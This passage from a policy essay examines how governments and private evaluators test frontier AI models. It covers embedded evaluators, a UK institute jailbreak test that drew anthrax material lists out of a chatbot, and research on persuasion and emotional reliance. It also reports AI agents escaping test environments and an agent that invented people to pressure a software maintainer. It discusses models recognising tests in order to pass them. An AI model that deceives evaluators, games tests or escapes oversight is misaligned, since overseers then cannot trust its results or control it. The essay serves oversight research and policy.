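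Two months later, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic report on the dangers of automating AI research more harshly, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

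Anthropic invited these reviews, and a company that refused outside scrutiny might have weaker reports that nobody could criticise. The fourth premise therefore looks sound even for a developer that takes the danger seriously. But a private organisation found the problems, which is awkward for anyone defending a government institute.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, external testers mostly examined finished models from outside the company. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and speak to staff.

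The timing of tests matters more for loss of control than for most other risks. A test just before public release could come too late, because a developer can use a model for its own research before any customer sees it, and recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the danger from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The Commons committee counts weak controls on internal use, training and containment as one of Britain's ten gaps.

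Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions but can make them remove certain sensitive details.

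OpenAI followed in mid-November by signing agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor has an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR is now embedded in two of the leading companies, so a mistake in its methods could mislead the public about both.

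The first large assessment at Anthropic shows how redaction works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew that most of the best evidence was missing, which is far better than not knowing, but they had to take METR's word for what that evidence showed.

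An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it as well as who edits its reports. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they examine. Yet its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays for the work and the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a common pool or from governments, and that it is paying directly because neither source exists yet.

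METR's position is better because donors fund it, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Gyges (2026) still has doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which he wrote a month before the October announcement in reply to an essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei had proposed embedding evaluators, citing the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Gyges notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI laboratories. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

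The charge of bias is hard to reconcile with METR's record of criticising Anthropic in public. But in its March and November reviews, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so publishing the reviews did not threaten a release. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if embedded evaluators concluded that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to use.

Gyges is plainly right about authority. A bank supervisor works for the state and has the law behind them, whereas METR's staff have access only with the companies' consent. But the UK institute also depends on that consent, and at present it sees less than METR does.

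A government could also pay private evaluators instead of employing its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute help set requirements for testing firms, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. Someone in government would still need to know enough to write the requirements and notice when a certified firm was doing poor work. This need supports having a skilled public body, but not necessarily one that carries out every test.

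### How a government test proceeds

A test begins when a developer agrees to share a model, usually before its release. Testers first measure what the model can do, for example by asking it to attack a simulated network. They may ask the developer to switch off the safeguards for this step, because a refusal reveals little about the model's ability. They then test the safeguards to find out whether a determined user could get past them.

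The *New York Times* watched part of a safeguard test in London in May 2026. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used their own program to send it thousands of questions and prompts. Eventually the chatbot gave them a list of materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions. The same team had recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice.

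The testers send what they find to developers. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team. The institute publishes some of its findings and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies. It can work quickly. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its results six days later.

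Some problems are much easier to fix than others. If testers find a way round a filter, engineers can block it, though the testers may soon find another. A skill such as hacking is harder to remove because it overlaps with ordinary programming, so the developer may have to limit who can use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos, offering it only to selected partners. A tendency to deceive operators would be even harder to fix. The developer could retrain the model until it stopped deceiving people in tests, but would then have to work out whether the model had become honest or had only learned to recognise the tests.

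### Why finding nothing proves less than finding something

If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can break into networks of that kind under those conditions. If it fails, it might lack the ability, or the testers might have used poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. If Davies's team had given up on ChatGPT after five hours, it would have had no successful attack to report, even though the safeguards would have been just as weak.

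A worrying result is less conclusive when the test measures a tendency. A model that lies to its operator in a made-up office scenario might be treating the exercise as fiction, so testers have to check whether it behaves the same way in other settings. The result still gives them a specific behavior to investigate.

The model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. METR wrote in its March review that this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, and recommended that the company investigate it more deeply. The UK institute has a research team working on the same problem.

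Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is honest if deceptive models can recognize tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would seriously deceive its operators, that a test catches such a model 80% of the time, and that an honest model always passes. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is deceptive to about 2%. If a deceptive model recognizes half of the tests that would have caught it and behaves well in those, the test catches it only 40% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If it recognizes every test, the chance stays at 10% after a pass, though the testers may feel reassured.

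Evidence from ordinary use can help. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This was sensible reasoning about a model that was probably safe. But the evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release it. When a danger might be irreversible, waiting for such evidence defeats the purpose of testing.

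In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra says she thinks plans for auditing AI companies are ahead of the science. She says nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the benchmarks. Companies also don't make the kind of standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

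Her objection applies to both public and private testers. It is a serious problem for the fifth premise, because a tester can warn people only about signs it knows how to detect. The objection is also a reason to fund research on better tests, which companies have little incentive to share. For now, a government that is told testers found nothing should ask how hard they looked and whether the model could have detected the testing.

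### What happens when a test goes badly

If the UK institute discovered, a week before a model's release, that the model repeatedly hides its actions from a monitor, it could explain the finding, warn ministers and the security agencies, and publish it. But it could not stop the release, which would be the developer's decision. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, and it wants the government to have a power to restrict or halt deployment.

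Other testers are in different positions.

| Tester | How it gets access | What it can do after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | The developer agrees | Tell the developer, advise ministers, publish |
| US centre | The developer agrees | Tell the developer and the White House |
| METR at Anthropic | The company agrees | Publish, after any redactions |
| The four assessors at OpenAI | The company agrees, within a set scope | Publish, after any redactions or delay |
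| European Commission | The law requires it | Restrict the model's sale, impose a fine |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion.

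A fine that large gives companies a reason to cooperate, but the Commission has hardly tested its powers. In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and got into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models on sale but little power over unreleased ones, even though a system might first escape before its release.

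The American government has shown that a state can influence a model's release without formal power to do so. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported in July that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Informal pressure can work fast, but it leaves no published standard for companies to follow or courts to review.

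### Access that others can withdraw

The White House exposed the weakness of voluntary access in September 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

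The administration dropped its request after 17 days, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. The interruption was short but long enough for a developer to release a model, and Britain had no legal means of ending it sooner.

A British law requiring access would help only partly. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might release it elsewhere first, and an AI system that escaped control would not stay in the countries where it was on sale. A ban on selling untested models would be even harder to enforce for models that anyone can download.

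In the United States, a different worry is whether a public tester can be independent of the government that runs it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes the US centre as tiny. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent institute has also been its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

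Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both are possible, and because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders have no good way to tell which is happening. By contrast, the American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, so car buyers do not have to rely on the agency's independence from the White House.

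The American testing framework has the same problem. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary scheme for assessing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and officials completed it by its deadline in early August. More than a month later, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published it. It makes sense to keep individual test questions secret, since developers could train models on them, but nobody outside can judge whether the tests are any good if the whole framework is secret. Even an excellent test of hacking ability would not show whether a model tends to resist control.

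These cases weaken one of the main reasons for a public tester. A government institute has no shares to protect, but its ministers may want investment, good relations with AI companies or a national lead in the technology, which can create a different conflict of interest. Publishing results, appointing a director for a fixed term and reporting to the legislature as well as to ministers would all reduce that conflict.

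### What voluntary testing has achieved

Defenders of the British model can cite results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and Davies says companies strengthen their systems in response. Companies have good reasons to accept free expert help in finding problems before criminals or journalists do. They might also speak more openly to a tester that cannot fine them, although nobody has shown how much more.

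Those reasons are strongest when a fix is quick and easy. Engineers might close a gap in a filter in a few days, whereas a finding that a model resists correction could require months of retraining while competitors release their own models. The institute's record therefore shows that developers respond to problems they can easily fix, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to the finding that matters most for loss of control.

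Another defence is that testers are useful to a government even if their work never changes a model, because ministers can ask them whether an alarming report is true instead of relying on a developer's lobbyists. The institute had about 100 employees by May 2026, in a department that had employed one frontier AI researcher three years earlier. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the then prime minister, Keir Starmer. Recruitment is hard, though, since most staff can earn no more than £145,000 and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies.

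The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell shows how directly this advice can reach the prime minister. In an exchange published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked the prime minister how Britain would defend itself against AI systems that advance faster than people can keep them safe. Burnham answered by quoting the letter, which had arrived the day before. He called for "a new conversation about AI" and said he would publish the letter that afternoon. An outside evaluator could have written a similar letter, but the prime minister would probably have taken longer to quote it.

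Advice has been slower to become law. In 2023, Sunak put off legislating until the institute had learned more about the technology. Three years later, the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

Technical staff can also help a government prepare for an emergency. If an agent escaped from a company's computers, officials would need to know quickly whether it could copy itself, which systems it might attack and whom to call to shut it down. People who have spent months testing similar models could answer some of these questions within hours. But they would first have to hear about the escape, and British law does not yet require developers to report one. In the United States, where policy had relied on voluntary promises, the president's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

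## Near-term social harms as the second reason

The ministers who founded the UK institute wanted it to study both loss of control and social harms such as bias and misinformation. Near-term social harms are harms to people and institutions from AI already in use, such as discrimination, deception, fraud and unhealthy reliance on chatbots. A government that rejected every forecast of catastrophe could still set up a testing body to address these harms. The case for doing so depends on how much harm AI is causing and whether testing the models would prevent much of it.

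### Three contrasts in one name

People use "near-term" to draw three contrasts at once between these harms and a catastrophe, and only the first is about timing. These harms are happening now, while a catastrophe would come later. They are also probable, while a catastrophe may never come, and they are spread across many people instead of arriving as a single disaster. These features often go together, but they can easily occur separately, as three invented cases show.

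If a ministry's software wrongly stops one parent's welfare payments, the harm clearly fits the name "near-term social harm", because it is present, likely to recur, and falls on one household at a time. But if a faulty update to the same software stopped a million payments on the same morning, the harm would be as concentrated as that of a power cut.

A foreign agency could run thousands of chatbots that pose as local voters in the last week of a close election. The technology already exists, but nobody knows how likely such a campaign is to change the result. If it did, the harm would affect the whole country at once and might be hard to undo. This is a near-term risk, like biased hiring software, but its harm would be more concentrated, which makes it closer to a catastrophe.

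Criminals clone grandchildren's voices to defraud thousands of pensioners of a few hundred pounds each. This harm is present, probable and widely spread, but it is also misuse, which the British government classed separately from societal harms in 2023. Criminals could also use cloned voices to deceive the staff of one bank and cause a single large loss.

Loss of control does not fit neatly on one side of these contrasts either. AI agents had already escaped their test environments by the summer of 2026, and the harm from gradual disempowerment would be spread across nearly everyone. The timing of a harm is therefore a poor guide to who should deal with it. A more useful guide is whether the harm comes from the model itself or from how someone uses it.

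### Discrimination in automated decisions

One of the clearest British examples is a machine-learning program that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to flag claims for advances of universal credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to check for fraud. The department's analysis in February 2024 found that the program wrongly flagged people from some groups more often than others, with statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not checked for differences by race or sex. An official still decides each claim, so the analysis does not show how many people went without money. But the program flagged the claims, so there is little doubt that it caused the differences in who was flagged.

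Experimenters can isolate bias more cleanly by changing one detail at a time. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington put names associated with white or Black men and women on more than 550 real résumés, and had three language models rank them for job openings. The models favoured the white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and the female-associated names in 11%. The résumés were otherwise the same, so only the names can explain the gap. Such a bias could keep people from getting jobs, but the experiment doesn't show that it has, because nobody was actually applying. The models tested are also now old.

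### Political persuasion and false content

The UK institute has done more on persuasion than on any other harm in this group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with about 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group, chosen at random, had no persuasive conversation, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the AI.

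The models moved opinion by 9.4 points in an average set-up. The researchers also varied the set-up to find out what made a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second program that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
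| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Using personal information to tailor AI's messages to each voter made very little difference, though many people fear that this is how AI will win voters over. Persuasion also didn't require a giant model. When a program picked its replies, one small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a leading company's model or being subject to its safeguards.

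The most persuasive set-ups produced the most factual claims, but those claims were less likely to be accurate. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in one experiment, the shares were 56% and 70%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move opinion by about 16 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

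The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more convincing. A model that makes 25 claims in a short conversation may include false ones because it runs out of accurate ones. Whatever the reason, voters may still come away believing some of the false claims.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared current models with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in 18,978 text conversations. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Coaching from the same AI did not close the gap. But the AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it match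 them by writing about 50 words at a time and waiting a minute and a half before each reply. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

Randomised trials like these are strong evidence that AI changed participants' opinions, but they don't show that it has changed the result of an election. The researchers paid participants to take part, whereas a voter can end the conversation at any time. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If a campaign persuaded one voter in 100 to have such a conversation, the conversation moved them by 10 points, and 40% of the effect lasted until polling day, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.04 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that turning an ability to persuade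 into real influence may be hard. He distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

A chatbot that people already consult doesn't have this difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. If a popular chatbot had pushed one party, it would have had a large audience that trusted it enough to ask. However, the institute found no sign of harm from ordinary use. In its trials, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot ended up with almost exactly the same knowledge as people who searched the web. The institute adds that other studies disagree.

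This research is also relevant to loss of control. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen, a researcher at the institute, argues that influence over people is part of how many other dangers arise, including an AI system's escape. The agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026 was attempting this kind of influence. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) mentions the incident alongside fake job applicants and extremist recruiters.

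### Emotional reliance on chatbots

A third of the British adults in the institute's survey of 2,028 people had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a small minority used apps designed for companionship.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested what this does to people by varying a chatbot's friendliness like the dose of a drug. They altered the internal workings of an open model to produce five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. The people from the survey then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

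The relationship-seeking versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to four points. People who talked to these versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sign of attachment grew stronger over the month. Moderately friendly versions produced the strongest attachment, because the most intense ones put people off. The researchers found no benefit to mental or social health after four weeks. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern, in which people want something more while liking it less, to the early stages of dependence.

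That comparison may be too strong for an average rise of about six points in sadness at saying goodbye. But the trial showed that a chatbot's manner causes attachment, which surveys alone could not show. A second trial by the institute suggests that people also act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people, some of whom discussed personal matters such as their health with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of that group later said they had followed its advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

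The evidence on self-harm is weaker, although the harm is far worse. No ethical experiment could expose suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage them, so researchers rely on what people report:

- *Survey answers.* *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) covers 202 people with recent mental health problems. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more chatbot behaviour that made harm easier. They may also have raised more dangerous subjects.
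- *Reports from people who say they were harmed.* *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts sent to a support group by users, relatives and friends. Many described a chatbot that seemed to confirm delusional beliefs. Only people with something to report filled in the form, and the paper warns that its findings show neither how common such harm is nor that chatbots caused it.
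- *Reviews of earlier research.* A paper in *JMIR Mental Health* links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse symptoms and suicidal acts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*. It also finds possible benefits, including short-term relief from loneliness.

Ben Tappin, who co-led the *Science* study, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot harms or helps people depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who would have called a friend may be worse off talking to a chatbot, while someone who would have told nobody may be better off. Most of the 202 people in the survey had turned to AI because of the consequences they expected from confiding in another person, even though care was within reach, and some of them may otherwise have told nobody.

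More than a billion people use chatbots, and some of them will take their own lives for reasons unrelated to AI, so a list of deaths is not enough to determine how many a chatbot caused. A single case can still be convincing. If a transcript shows a chatbot discouraging a suicidal teenager from telling anyone, a court can judge what part that played in the death without knowing the average effect of chatbots on other users.

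### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the easiest of these harms to trace to AI, because the image would not exist without the AI tool. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count depends partly on where its analysts look, but better searching could hardly explain such a large rise.

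Criminals stole £1.17 billion from customers of British banks through payment fraud of all kinds in 2024, about the same as in 2023, according to the trade body UK Finance. Nobody knows how much of that fraud involved AI, and a victim who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether AI wrote it. AI might have increased the number of convincing scams while banks got better at blocking payments, or it might have saved criminals some work without increasing what they stole. AI's role is clearer in individual cases. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* says criminals already use AI for more convincing fraud and to make intimate images without consent, but gives no figures for either.

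### From these harms to a state tester

An argument from these harms to state testing runs parallel to the one from loss of control, with fewer steps:

1. AI is already causing these harms.
2. Developers, left to themselves, do too little to prevent them.
3. Testing models centrally can reduce them.

If all three premises hold, the state has reason to test models for social harms. The first premise holds for at least some of these harms, and sexual deepfakes alone would establish it.

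Developers have mixed incentives. A warm, engaging chatbot keeps customers, and companies often train models on people's immediate reactions. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that these reactions overstate how much people will like such a chatbot after a month. The researchers also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. In the persuasion study, the newer version of GPT-4o was more convincing than the older one but less accurate. Attachment and false claims can both result when a company optimises for something else and does not check for them, so these findings do not prove that companies wanted either.

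On the other hand, victims of these harms or their families can sue, which makes the market failure less severe than it is for extinction. Lawsuits after the deaths of young users have already pushed companies to change their safeguards. Liability works worst when people don't know they have been harmed. For example, a job applicant usually won't find out that a model ranked her low because of her name.

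### Harms that depend on where a model is used

The weakest premise is that central testing can reduce these harms. The AI Safety Institute itself pointed out the difficulty in *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, its 2024 announcement of grants for outside researchers. It explained that the risks depend "not just on the models themselves" but also on the systems and infrastructure around them.

A central tester can miss a lot. The institute would have had no reason to examine the welfare program, for example, because it was not a frontier model. Even when a ministry uses a frontier model, the harm depends largely on the instructions, the records and the staff. A model that treats all names equally could still discriminate if an employer told it to mark down gaps in employment, which would hurt mothers in particular, while a biased model might do no harm if the employer used it only to correct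 spelling.

Someone therefore has to examine the whole system where it operates, and Britain already has regulators with legal powers to do so. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which covers some automated decisions about people. Ofcom regulates online safety, the Competition and Markets Authority protects consumers, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks. These bodies can investigate organisations that are unwilling to cooperate, and most can impose fines, whereas the institute can only request access.

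A regulator that went to the ministry could compare actual decisions across groups, check how often officials overruled the program, and talk to people who had lost money. Laboratory tests of the underlying model would not provide this information. The regulator could then order changes.

But existing regulators also have gaps. Their laws are organized by sector, and a chatbot that acts as search engine, tutor and confidant crosses most of those sectors. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly for services where people share content with one another, so it does not fit private conversations with a chatbot well. Few regulators have staff who could examine how a large language model works, or access to one before its release.

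The institute tried to fill some of this gap with grants. It chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists projects on AI-generated disinformation during security emergencies, language models in clinics, training for trade union members and the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. One project, led partly from the Health and Safety Executive, a regulator, studies AI in high-hazard industries. Another, at the University of Nottingham, is designing ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. The institute has separately funded research on the design of companion apps, as Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* reports.

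It also set up a Societal Resilience team to monitor how people and organisations use AI. The team's first four priorities were emotional dependence, fraud and crime, overreliance on AI in critical decisions, and instability in financial markets. Discrimination was not among them, and ministers had removed bias from the institute's remit in 2025. Grants and monitoring like this are useful, but they are research on society and do not depend on early access to unreleased models, which is the institute's main advantage over a university.

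### The case for testing at source

The best reply is that a flaw in a popular model reaches all its users at once, as does the fix, while a regulator can inspect only one hospital or employer at a time. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. If a flaw led the chatbot to respond dangerously to one in 1,000 of them, 1,200 people would receive such a response every week, mostly at home, where regulators don't carry out inspections.

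Finding a flaw like that in the model can take little work. Kirk and colleagues compared their 100 models by giving each one the same 100 prompts and having another AI model score the 10,000 answers, which can be done without recruiting participants. Swapping names on résumés is nearly as easy. In July 2025 the institute also took part in an international exercise that tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which suggests that government testers can add social harms to their existing security work.

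But automated tests measure only the model's contribution to the harm. Gausen points out that influence also depends on the user, the setting and how long the conversations continue. An automated test can detect a flattering reply, but it can't determine whether a month of such replies will leave a lonely person worse off. She considers randomised trials with real people the best way to find out. A four-week trial with 2,000 people is too slow to repeat for every new model, particularly when the institute may have only days to test it.

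The work by Kirk and colleagues suggests a way round this. Researchers could run a long trial once to learn which behaviour causes attachment and at what strength, then use a quick test to measure that behaviour in each new model. The trial team has already placed the typical 2025 model on the trial's dose scale, a little over a quarter of the way from the trial model's default manner to its warmest version. The trial used a cross-section of British adults and one fairly old model, so someone would need to confirm that the same dose has the same effect with newer models and with people at greater risk.

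Testing at source is much less effective against people who build or alter their own tools. The *Science* study turned a small open model into a skilled persuader, and a criminal can remove the safeguards from an open image generator on a home computer. A government tester might persuade developers not to release such a model, or to filter abusive images out of its training data first. The institute announced work with government and outside experts on AI-generated child abuse material in December 2025. Once a model is public, though, the police, banks and image-sharing websites have most of the useful controls.

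The argument therefore supports central testing most strongly for emotional reliance, because a few companies decide how their chatbots behave and hundreds of millions of people talk to them in private. It is fairly strong for political slant in a popular chatbot. It is weak for discrimination, because most of the important facts are in the employer's or the ministry's records, and for fraud, because a bank can protect customers by delaying a suspicious payment, whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

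Even for emotional reliance, the institute would need help from a regulator. Suppose it found a new chatbot far more likely than its rivals to discourage unhappy users from seeing friends. The developer might not want to change a feature that customers enjoy, and the institute could not force it to. Ofcom or the Competition and Markets Authority might have the power to act but would not know about the feature until complaints arrived. The institute could give them the test results and explain how to repeat the test on the next version.

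## How national mandates rank the risks

Few governments publish a ranked list of AI risks. Most rank them indirectly, through the names they give their testing bodies, the dangers their ministers mention and the work they fund. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an "AI Safety Institute". By the end of 2026 neither institute's name included "safety", and the two governments treated loss of control very differently.

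### Safety and security

In engineering, safety usually means preventing a machine from harming people, while security means protecting it from theft or deliberate damage. At a nuclear power station, safety engineers try to prevent a meltdown while guards keep out thieves and saboteurs. AI safety covers a wide range of risks, including accidents, biased decisions, chatbots that harm lonely users and systems that escape control. AI security focuses mainly on hostile people, such as terrorists, criminals and foreign agents, and involves the parts of the state that deal with them.

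Loss of control belongs under safety because it can happen without an attack. It can also fall under security if officials treat an escaping AI system as an intruder. An agent that steals passwords and hides its activity leaves much the same evidence as a human hacker, and the same specialists would probably have to find it. But this reasoning applies only to active loss of control, in which a system evades its overseers. If a ministry gradually becomes unable to run without its software, there is no intruder, and a security agency has no obvious reason to get involved.

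Bias fits even less well. A model can rank a job applicant low because of her name without anyone intending it, and few people would call that a threat to the nation.

English-speaking governments have to choose between "safety" and "security" when they name an institute, but the Chinese *anquan* and the German *Sicherheit* each cover both words. A Chinese translator could easily give "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" the same name.

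### Britain drops "safety"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and in each a person uses AI to do harm. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with government defence scientists. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

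Kyle argued that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe, and that the change would also help Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy". The same day, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. His economic argument resembled the Taskforce's original brief of April 2023.

Three days before the renaming, Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Some observers suspected that Britain was trying to please the United States. British officials said they had declined partly because the text did not deal adequately with national security. That reason is also consistent with the renaming, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the observers were right.

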